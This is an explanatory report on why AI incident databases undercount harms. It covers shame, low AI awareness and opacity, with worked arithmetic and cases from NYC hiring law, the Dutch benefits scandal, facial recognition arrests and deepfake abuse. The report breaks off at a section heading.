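# How stigma and low literacy bias AI incident databases used for policy

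## What AI incident databases record, and how missing reports distort them

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or came close to doing so. They are modeled on those in aviation and medicine, where shared records of accidents and near misses have helped prevent repeat failures. Most entries are based on news stories. An editor or software groups the articles about one event, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a phone call in a cloned voice, under one title and date.

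Researchers, insurers and governments want records of AI incidents for different reasons. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating insurance risks among the uses. They also note that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Still, the definitions in use share a core: an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

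The number of entries in an AI incident database is a count of recorded harms, though people often quote it as if it measured all harm. A harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and talks about it, and only if a journalist and then a database pick it up. Some victims keep quiet because they are ashamed, and others never learn that AI played a part. If their harms go unrecorded more often than other people's, the databases distort which AI harms seem common as well as undercounting the total. The size and cause of this distortion remain open questions. The habits of the press, the design of the AI systems and the databases' own definitions could produce similar gaps even if no victim were ashamed or unaware of AI's role.

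### The main collections

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from anyone and has human editors review them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether they are true. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) put the collection at 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By September the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, which suggests a collection of just under 1,700, although entry numbers are not an exact count.

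The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much larger and mostly automatic. It belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich democracies. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

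Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) in mid-2026, for a total of 14,530. The site listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of about 33 a day. Hazards make up a good part of the total and can be quite remote from any victim. For example, the entries for 5 December include a conference speech in which the head of MI6 warned about AI. The OECD reasonably describes the site as a "media discourse monitor".

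AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has an even wider scope. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, report that its repository holds more than 1,500 "incidents and issues", based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. AIID's editors exclude issues because their definition of an incident requires an event in which a risk has already come true. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog of submissions that failed this test. News about a dubious algorithm can therefore be counted in AIAAIC but not in AIID.

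The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the reports in AIID and classify them along five taxonomies, so that policymakers and researchers can follow trends (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It adds no cases of its own, so it misses any incident that AIID misses. On the MIT overview page, malicious use is the domain with the most incidents, most of them fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Deepfake video generation is the most frequent purpose of the AI systems involved. According to the page, voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* scores the severity of each incident separately on 13 kinds of harm, so the scores don't show harm that builds up across many small events, such as the displacement of workers.

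### How the counts reach the press and policymakers

In the best-documented case, AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, published a blog post on 2 February 2026 summarising the 108 incident entries added over the previous three months. One section heading in the post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later The Guardian published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was Atherton's informal post, which described what the editors had added to the collection. It did not estimate how many people deepfake fraud had reached or give a rate of any kind. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the episode as a warning. One of its co-authors, McGregor, heads the organisation behind AIID, so the warning does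 not come from an opponent of the database.

In *The era of 'seeing is believing' is over*, an article on deepfake fraud, Tallant, the head of a software company, cites the 108 new entries as a measure of the threat and calls them the tip of the iceberg. But the 108 cover every kind of AI incident, including a cat run over by a robotaxi and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a drive-through. Atherton's passage on fraud cites 19 entries by number, and the full list has perhaps ten more of the kind. Tallant may well be right that many more cases go unrecorded, but the total of 108 is a poor measure of deepfake fraud.

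*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, treated the same source more carefully. It reported that AI incidents in AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. It also quoted Atherton's caveats that journalists cover only some real incidents, contributors submit only some of those, and part of the rise reflects growing media scrutiny. Stanford University's yearly AI Index, a standard reference for officials, also prints AIID counts, which RockCyber, a consultant's blog, gives as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. People tend to drop such caveats when they copy a figure into a slide or a briefing.

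The OECD built AIM to supply evidence for AI policy. In February 2026 it published an analysis of the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on managing AI incidents, where AIID's director presented the collection. The slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), take their title from the number of reports AIID held at the time. Both the analysis and the presentation provide background for policy, but neither ties a rule or a budget to an incident count. Still, their audience decides which harms should get rules and budgets first, and for that decision the ranking of harms matters more than the total.

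### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. The harm must be detectable (detection), and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it must be made and survive (recording), then reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

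For example, a case in AIM from Miaoli, Taiwan, passed all six. A scammer courted an 81-year-old man with AI-generated photographs and then asked him for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the pictures as AI-generated and stepped in before he lost anything. The press reported the case, and it became an AIM entry on 5 December 2026.

Now suppose a second man gets the same photographs and pays from his phone at home. He may believe in the woman for months, and the scam will go undetected until he or someone close to him has doubts. Even if he finds out, he will probably assume the photographs are stolen snapshots of a real person and see himself as the victim of a romance scam, without considering AI. In Miaoli the bank's staff supplied the knowledge the victim lacked, but a man paying at home has nobody to do that. Low AI awareness, meaning a limited ability to recognise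 that an AI system was involved, acts mainly at this second filter.

Next he deletes the chat because he cannot bear to look at it, and loses the photographs too. The bank's log shows a transfer that he authorised himself. If the evidence does survive, he still has to tell someone, such as the bank, the police, a daughter or a reporter. Stigma has most of its effect at this step, because he expects blame and a loss of standing if people hear how he lost his savings. Mengesha and colleagues name "disclosure incentive" and "victim voice" among the biases throughout the funnel, and stigma fits under both. The deleted chat suggests that stigma can also cause evidence to be lost one step earlier.

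Even if he tells the police and they tell a local paper, the story still has to reach AIM's news feed or an AIID contributor, which is more likely if it is in English. His case would pass the last filter, because a financial loss from AI-generated images fits every definition above. That filter excludes other harms entirely, such as a slow decline that no one can link to a specific event.

Shame and poor awareness do not explain every loss in the first half of the funnel. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The applicants see only a refusal. Even if they understood machine learning, they would not know that a model had marked down their address, because nobody told them a model was used. Better literacy does not fix this opacity. Abercrombie and colleagues write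 that most citizens are badly informed about AI's harms and that it is therefore little surprise that they often fail to report them. That is plausible, but they offer it as a premise for their taxonomy, not as a finding, and it leaves out people who had no means of being informed.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the databases are most likely to include acute, dramatic harms that plainly involve AI and affect vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking people. Their examples are a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates and a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. They sort harms into high, moderate and low chances of inclusion by reasoning from how the databases work, without measuring the probabilities.

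### The arithmetic of missing reports

The chance that a harm of a given kind ends up as a record in a given database is its inclusion probability. Write $H$ for the number of true harms, $\pi$ for the inclusion probability and $R$ for the number of records. If each harm that gets through produces one record, then on average

$$R = H \times \pi, \qquad \pi = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6,$$

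where each $p$ is the chance of passing one filter for a harm that has passed all the earlier ones. Because the chances are conditional in this way, the multiplication holds even when the filters are related, for example when people who recognise AI are also readier to complain.

Take 100,000 romance scams with AI-generated photographs, and give the filters some invented chances:

| Filter | Chance of passing | Scams left |
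|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 80,000 |
| Attribution | 25% | 20,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 10,000 |
| Disclosure | 20% | 2,000 |
| Capture | 5% | 100 |
| Scope | 100% | 100 |

No single filter in the table is extreme, but together they reduce the inclusion probability to 0.1% because, as Mengesha and colleagues write, the biases compound multiplicatively. If one kind of harm is a third as likely as another to pass attribution and a quarter as likely to pass disclosure, it is a twelfth as visible.

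Now suppose there are 1,000 crashes of self-driving cars, and 10% of them enter the database because crashes leave wreckage and police reports. That also makes 100 records, so the two problems look equally large in the database even though the first is 100 times as large as the second.

This is differential under-reporting, in which some harms, or some groups of victims, go missing more than others. Uniform under-reporting would be a much milder problem. If every kind of harm had a 1% chance of inclusion, multiplying all the counts by 100 would correct them, and the shares and rankings would already be right. When the probabilities differ, no single multiplier can correct the counts. In the example, scams make up 50% of the two harms combined in the database, but their true share is 99%.

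Changes over time bring a further difficulty, which the next table shows with the same invented figures.

| | True harms | Inclusion probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, year 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Scams, year 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Scams, year 2, if harm doubles | 200,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Scams, year 2, if reporting doubles | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 |

The last two rows give the same count because doubling the probability that an incident is recorded has the same effect on the count as doubling the harm. It does not take much to double that probability. If a campaign against victim-blaming raised the chance that a scam victim discloses from 20% to 40%, and every other filter stayed the same, the database would show twice as many scams even if the actual number had not changed.

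Between May and July 2026, AIID gained 148 entries, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. In the roundup for those months, Atherton explains that he had deliberately gone back through the local press there, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. Limits on collection can also lower the count. RockCyber relays an analysis that attributed a dip in AIID's intake during 2022 to such a limit, rather than to a true decline in incidents.

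If the inclusion probability of a harm stays constant, it cancels out of the growth rate. The number of scam records then doubles when scams double, whether the database includes one scam in ten or one in a thousand. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons between two periods are more robust than absolute numbers if the method of measurement stays fixed. Constant probabilities do not correct the ranking of harms, however, because crashes and scams will still tie at 100 records each while their inclusion probabilities stay constant.

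The total number of records can also grow at a different rate from actual harms, even when the probability of recording each type of harm stays constant. If crashes double to 2,000 and scams stay at 100,000, records rise by 50%, from 200 to 300, while true harms rise by 1%, from 101,000 to 102,000, because crashes are much more likely to be recorded. Booth's figure for AIID was also 50% a year, and readers can't tell from that figure alone how much actual harms grew.

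The probabilities that incidents are recorded also change over time. Atherton concedes this for AIID in the remark about media scrutiny. AIM replaced an older kind of classifier with language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been re-labelling the earlier entries to match. Abraham and colleagues point out that true harm is the product of exposure (such as miles driven or conversations held) and the rate of harm per unit of exposure. A count can therefore rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because more of the harm gets reported. Researchers cannot separate these causes using the count alone, and models meant to separate them need data from outside the database.

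Stigma and low awareness can badly distort the comparison between harms while accounting for only part of the missing reports. In the invented scam example, if every victim recognised the AI and every victim whose evidence survived spoke up, attribution and disclosure would both be 100%. The inclusion probability would rise from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold gain that is large enough to overturn many rankings. But 98,000 of the 100,000 scams would still be missing: 20,000 that nobody detected, 40,000 that left no lasting record and 38,000 that the press or the database did not pick up.

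Stigma can strongly reduce disclosure without visibly affecting the number of records in a database. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Victims find it hard to talk about, but cases that come out make news. The low chance that a victim discloses a case, multiplied by the high chance that a disclosed case is recorded, may therefore give an ordinary probability of inclusion in the database. To show that stigma matters, a researcher has to ask victims whether they told anyone, because the number of records doesn't measure disclosure separately.

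### Records that stand for one victim or for thousands

Each database entry adds the same amount to the total, but entries vary widely in how many people and events they cover. In Atherton's February list, one entry covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. Another covers at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, after someone reportedly made and sold sexual deepfakes of them, and a third concerns a couple in Ottawa. The summer list has one entry for more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and separate entries for two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart.

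AI incident databases count events, and an event is roughly what news coverage treats as one story. An interview with a victim produces a story about that person, while a prosecutor's charges or a company's statistic produces a story covering many cases of the same sort of harm. This may matter a good deal for victims who never speak publicly, since they can still enter a database as part of an anonymous total in such an announcement. It also means that how much harm an entry represents is often uncertain. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable.

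AIM also has the reverse problem, duplicate entries. Its software attaches articles to an event for about four days, so a later follow-up story, such as news of a lawsuit or a long feature, is likely to become a new entry, and one death can be counted several times.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered both effects when they searched the two databases for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. AIID had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The team estimated that the entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025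 for 2025, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories. In AIM, the matches rose from eight to 77. Removing duplicates and composites left one entry for 2024 and three for 2025. The measured increase therefore ranges from threefold to at least five-thousandfold, depending on whether one counts deduplicated entries, all entries, or estimated conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum for the true number of harms, because so many go unreported that even a database with duplicates will usually undercount them. That is a reasonable assumption for most harms. Strictly, the counts are a minimum for alleged harms, since AIID's editors do not adjudicate the allegations, and AIM's count is a minimum only if hazards are excluded.

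The coverage ratio, which is recorded harms divided by an independent estimate of all such harms, expresses how far the true number lies above the recorded minimum. It is the closest anyone can get to observing an inclusion probability, and it works only if both numbers refer to the same unit, place and period. For example, nobody can divide twelve entries by an estimate of conversations until they decide whether the entry on OpenAI's statement counts as one harm or as one for each user it covers.

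## Victims who cannot tell that AI was involved

A harm is recorded as an AI incident only if somebody connects it to an AI system. Victims miss that connection for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One reason is opacity. For example, software that scores CVs might unfairly mark down a woman applying for a job in New York, and she might get a two-line rejection from an employer that never mentioned the software.

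Suppose instead that the employer did mention an "automated assessment", but she thought this meant that a clerk sorts the forms on a computer. Her obstacle would then be low AI awareness. If the employer put a clear notice on its website in English, but she reads mainly Spanish, or owns only a phone and rarely gets beyond the application form, she faces a language or digital barrier. She would face this barrier even if she knew a lot about AI.

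People often call all of this low literacy, but teaching does nothing about opacity. Suppose that victims can learn of the AI only from a notice or some other clue. Their chance of attributing the harm to AI is then

$$p_2 = d \times r \times k,$$

where $d$ is the chance that a clue reaches the victim at all, $r$ is the chance that someone who gets a clue can find and read it, and $k$ is the chance that someone who reads it understands that AI was involved. With invented values of 10%, 80% and 50%, the result is 4%. Perfect reading skills and perfect AI awareness would raise it to 10% and no further, because $d$ is a ceiling. If every victim received a clue and nothing else changed, it would rise to 40%.

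Companies left to themselves tend to keep $d$ low. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that without legislation, developers and users of AI systems have little incentive to acknowledge incidents, because doing so exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Opacity can also act one filter earlier, by keeping the victim from detecting the harm. The woman knows she didn't get the job but doesn't know the decision was unfair. She differs from what crime researchers call an unacknowledged victim, who can describe what happened but does not label it as a harm.

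Other AI, such as a driverless taxi, is easy to notice. Opacity therefore hides automated decisions from the databases much more than it hides crashes, even if no victim is ashamed to report harm.

### What people in the UK know about AI, and what they blame on it

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) provides the fullest recent evidence on awareness of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024, and 3,513 took part. Most answered online, but 222 were interviewed by phone because they did not use the internet or preferred the phone. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

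They gave everyone a definition of AI, explained that eight technologies use it to varying degrees, and asked whether people had heard of each.

| Use of AI | Share who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% |
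| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

At most half of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess cancer risk from a scan. People know much more about the AI that appears in the news than about the systems that help decide whether they get a loan or a benefit. Awareness of those systems had not risen significantly since the previous survey in 2022/23.

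Even these low figures probably overstate how many people could attribute a harm to AI. Someone may have heard that lenders use AI and still not know whether a model or a bank clerk rejected their application. The researchers asked about personal experience only for language models and mental health chatbots, because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had experienced the other uses, such as AI in loan decisions. A survey can find harms that were never reported to the press or a complaints office, but it cannot identify AI's role by asking people who were never told about it.

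The awareness figures are for the public as a whole, so they do not show whether poorer or less educated people know less. Pew Research Center tested this more directly for *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), giving about 11,000 US adults six multiple-choice questions about where AI is used, for example in a fitness tracker or an online shop's recommendations. Only 30% got all six right. People with more education and higher incomes did better, and older people did worse. Pew ran the test in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so the levels are out of date. The age gap remained in Pew's 2025 polling, in which younger adults were much more likely than older ones to say they had heard a lot about AI.

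Many people with few digital skills are concerned about AI. In the UK survey, 69% of them were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. They were less worried than average about language models, at 38% compared with 47%. If concern leads people to complain, low digital skills might reduce complaints about chatbots and increase complaints about automated decisions, but the increase would depend on people knowing about the decisions.

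The institutes also asked about four kinds of online harm that "may have been AI-generated". Of those surveyed, 61% reported false information, 58% financial fraud or scams, 58% deepfake images or videos, and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Overall, 67% had experienced some form of harm a few times, and 39% many times. For each kind of harm, at least 20% were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw.

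These answers measure encounters, a much broader category than injury. They count a person who scrolled past a fake video of a politician the same way as a person whose own face was in one. All four harms also come from online content, and the questions did not cover unfair loan refusals or wrongly stopped benefits, the areas where awareness was lowest.

The survey answers also do not establish that AI was involved. Fraudsters sent convincing emails long before language models existed, so someone who now blames AI for such an email may be wrong. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* nevertheless reported that most of the UK public "have experienced an AI-related harm". The institutes' own summary was not much more careful. It refers to high exposure to "AI-generated harms" and omits the "may".

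Self-reports can err in both directions. A father who hears a cloned voice and believes it was his son will leave AI out of his account, while another victim may blame AI for a scam message that a person wrote. Nobody checked the answers against the messages and images, so the two errors might cancel out, or one might be far larger.

Age and gender differences make the answers even harder to interpret. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% said they had come across deepfakes. They may see more of them because they spend more time online, or be quicker to suspect that a video is fake. Men reported more of these harms than women did, and the institutes suggest that women may avoid some harm by limiting what they do and post online, in which case the difference would reflect exposure rather than awareness. Anyone using such a survey as the denominator of a coverage ratio would first have to separate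 exposure from awareness.

### Two complaints in two years

New York City has used legislation to try to make hiring less opaque. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to enforce a requirement for bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. In principle, applicants learn about the algorithm in advance and can complain if something is wrong.

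Hardly anyone complained about AI hiring tools in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes a city spokesperson saying that no complaints had come in. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

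One possible explanation is that employers rarely broke the law. The agency took roughly this position when it told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comparison also leaves out employers that published no audit. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the basic errors in using incident counts, and a regulator that waits for complaints can easily make the same mistake.

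Applicants may also have had little evidence that an algorithm was involved. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only where the tool's output decides the matter alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Companies essentially judge for themselves whether they meet this test, according to *New Research*, a Consumer Reports article on the law's shortcomings. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that it need not notify applicants, who then cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no algorithm. "Job-seekers are none the wiser," the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, because all they get is a rejection,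 silence or an unexplained invitation to the next round.

Even a lawful notice can be easy to miss, because the employer may put it on the general careers section of its website without saying which jobs it concerns. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that student investigators who set out to find posted audit results sometimes found the task "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating". Poor design was a barrier for everyone, and low digital skills would make the search harder still.

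An applicant who suspects that AI was involved still has to fill in the complaint. In its official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks for the name and type of the tool, along with details of the job, any notice received and the suspected violation. Its example of a violation is the use of a tool without notice, but a person who received no notice is the least likely to know the tool's name. The agency also refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so someone who complains of unfair treatment without mentioning a missing audit or notice may not appear in the count of two.

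Finally, a complaint has to reach the agency. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and three-quarters never got through to the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

That failure rate is bad, but it explains little of the shortage of complaints. If both real complaints came by phone and real callers had the same one-in-four chance of getting through, two complaints would imply about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people. Twelve test calls give only a rough rate, and the complaints may have come through the website, but most people who could have complained probably never called.

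The available evidence does not show how much of that earlier loss came from employers that complied, applicants who had no way of knowing AI was involved, applicants who misunderstood a notice, or applicants who saw no point in complaining. The last group may be large. A complaint could lead to a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not require an employer to change or drop a tool that an audit shows to be biased. Applicants may also stay silent for fear of being known as difficult. The Comptroller recommended that the city research the low number of complaints, but the agency declined, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with these audits.

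WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a Research and Analytics Division, and is scrutinizing algorithmic decisions more closely. Any rise in known violations may therefore reflect closer checking.

The incident databases hold little on hiring. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the 721 incidents in AIID in August 2024 and classified 57 as related to labour. Of those, 21 came up in a search for the word "hiring", and some of these may be about something else and only mention hiring. The best known is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down women's applications. Reuters first reported this in 2018, using information from people familiar with the project. Rejected applicants could not have reported it because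 they could not see how the tool ranked them. The case entered the database because insiders talked, so an employer whose insiders stay quiet is unlikely to appear there.

### Dutch parents accused of fraud

Public bodies can know almost as little about their algorithms as the people affected by them. In 2026, state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to self-report the AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A few years earlier, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed that an algorithm can stay hidden for a long time even when its victims complain loudly.

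From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reports that a non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the official received no explanation for a high score. The authority demanded full repayment from many families over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Some owed tens of thousands of euros.

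These parents knew at once that they had been harmed. Many filed objections and went to court, where they argued about receipts, contracts and the law on repayment. The highest administrative court largely sided with the tax authority until it changed course in October 2019. When parents obtained their files late that year, officials had blacked out page after page. In July 2020, about seven years after the model flagged its first families, the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that the model had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

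Shame probably kept some parents from telling others that the state had treated them as fraudsters, though how many never spoke is unknown. But even parents who overcame their shame and fought in court for years did not mention a risk model, because nobody had told them there was one, so shame does not explain why the algorithm took so long to come to light. These parents' accounts could have produced news stories about a harsh tax office long before anyone could write a story about AI.

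The case also shows that attribution remains hard even after the facts are public. The model selected applications for scrutiny, while officials and judges applied the harsh repayment rules. Other families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies, which did not depend on the risk score. Not every family in the scandal was therefore a victim of the model, and nobody can say precisely how many were.

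### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Police facial recognition is a cleaner test of whether low awareness is the main obstacle, because nine in ten people in the UK survey had heard of it. If low awareness were the main obstacle, people whom police wrongly arrest after a false match should be able to work out what happened. The known cases suggest that general knowledge of the technology helps victims little unless they are told it was used in their case, though these cases come from the United States, where awareness may differ somewhat.

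Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, a detective showed him a still from the shop's camera, and Williams held it next to his face to show that he was not the man. One of the detectives then remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, which is how Williams learned that software had picked him out. He later went public with the help of civil liberties lawyers, though he told The New York Times that the arrest was humiliating and that his mother did not know about it.

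Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent most of a week in jail. In the sworn statement behind the warrant, a detective attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Reid's lawyers had to work out that it had been used.

Police often appear not to tell defendants that they used facial recognition. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on police records of more than 1,000 investigations that had used the technology. Officers often did not disclose its use to defendants, and some wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". By January 2025 the newspaper had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match.

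That number is a low minimum, because each of these people was cleared, found out about the software and was willing to have their name and face in the press. Most criminal cases in the United States end in a plea bargain, so a defendant may accept a deal without anyone examining how the police found him. Stigma also discourages reporting, since an arrest is shameful even for the innocent. But a defendant who never learns of the match cannot report an AI incident, even if he feels no shame.

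### Does low literacy cause under-reporting?

Abercrombie and colleagues assume that people report less because they know little about AI, and hope that a clear vocabulary of harms will "empower citizens and NGOs to report violations". Surveys support much of the claim that people know little about AI, but the link to reporting is an inference.

None of the research on awareness or complaints described here measured both in the same people. The UK survey covered awareness and encounters with possible AI harms, but not whether people had reported those harms. Pew's quiz measured recognition of AI, not complaints. The New York auditors counted complaints but did not ask job applicants what they knew. Together, these results show that awareness of some uses of AI is low and that complaints are rare, but not that the first causes the second. Complaints could instead be rare because AI use is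 opaque or because people gain nothing by complaining.

The cases suggest that opacity is a stronger explanation than low awareness. Parents who were willing to sue, and arrested men with lawyers, could not identify the algorithm until someone else revealed it. But these people are not representative, because journalists and courts tend to find determined people. Someone who received a clear notice and didn't understand it would not appear in these cases. Low awareness may well matter more among people whose experiences were never reported.

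There is even less evidence on how reading ability and language affect whether victims can tell that AI was involved. Victims may have trouble understanding a notice in English, which is a separate problem from the databases' bias towards English-language news. Surveys struggle to reach people with these difficulties. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that its survey sample probably contains too few people with low digital skills, even though it made a special effort to include them.

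Comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who know little would not show whether that knowledge leads people to complain more. According to Pew, the first group is better educated and richer. Its members are probably also more used to official forms and more likely to know a lawyer, and any of these differences could explain why they complain more. A better test would be to tell a random half of rejected applicants, in plain words and in their own language, that an algorithm had scored them. The difference in complaints between the two halves would measure the effect of disclosure. Teaching a random part of the informed half how such tools fail would then show whether this knowledge has any further effect on complaints.

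## Shame and silence after AI-made sexual images

People who discover a sexual deepfake of themselves can usually tell it is fake because they know they never posed for it. Once a victim has seen the image, low AI awareness and opacity should therefore matter less than they do in automated hiring or benefit decisions. Victims find it harder to tell someone about the image than to recognize it as fake.

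*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study, describes Riya (a pseudonym), a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi. Some of her peers circulated sexually explicit images with her manipulated face, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya wanted legal help but believed the police could not identify the culprits. She also feared that a complaint would attract the media and provoke retaliation.

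People close to Riya already knew about the images, but a complaint could have made many more people aware of them. Most cases reach an incident database through the kind of publicity she feared.

Victims also expect blame, often with good reason. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reports in its *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* that one in three young people blame the victim when nude images leak. It also reports that fear of shame and judgment grew that year as a reason for not disclosing. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) includes an interview with a girl in the Dominican Republic who had sent a photo of herself under pressure. Her parents punished her for it, and the family still brought it up in arguments years later.

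The victim of a deepfake took no photograph and sent nothing, but that spares her this sort of blame only if other people believe her. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that girls told the British online-safety group Internet Matters they would feel ashamed of a deepfake and feared that a parent or teacher might think it was real.

Children may also expect punishment. Another young woman in the Dominican Republic told UNICEF's interviewers that she hid the sexual photos people sent her on Facebook because her parents would have taken away her internet access. Blackmailers exploit such fears. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a survey of 1,953 young people, 11.3% had experienced sexual extortion, and two in five of those victims said the blackmailer had used digitally manipulated material. Some of that material may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than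 AI. A fake of either kind gives the blackmailer leverage only if victims expect other people to believe it or to think less of them for it.

Not all silence comes from shame, though. Riya doubted that the police could find anyone, and a victim who felt no shame could have doubted it too.

### How many Australian cases involved AI

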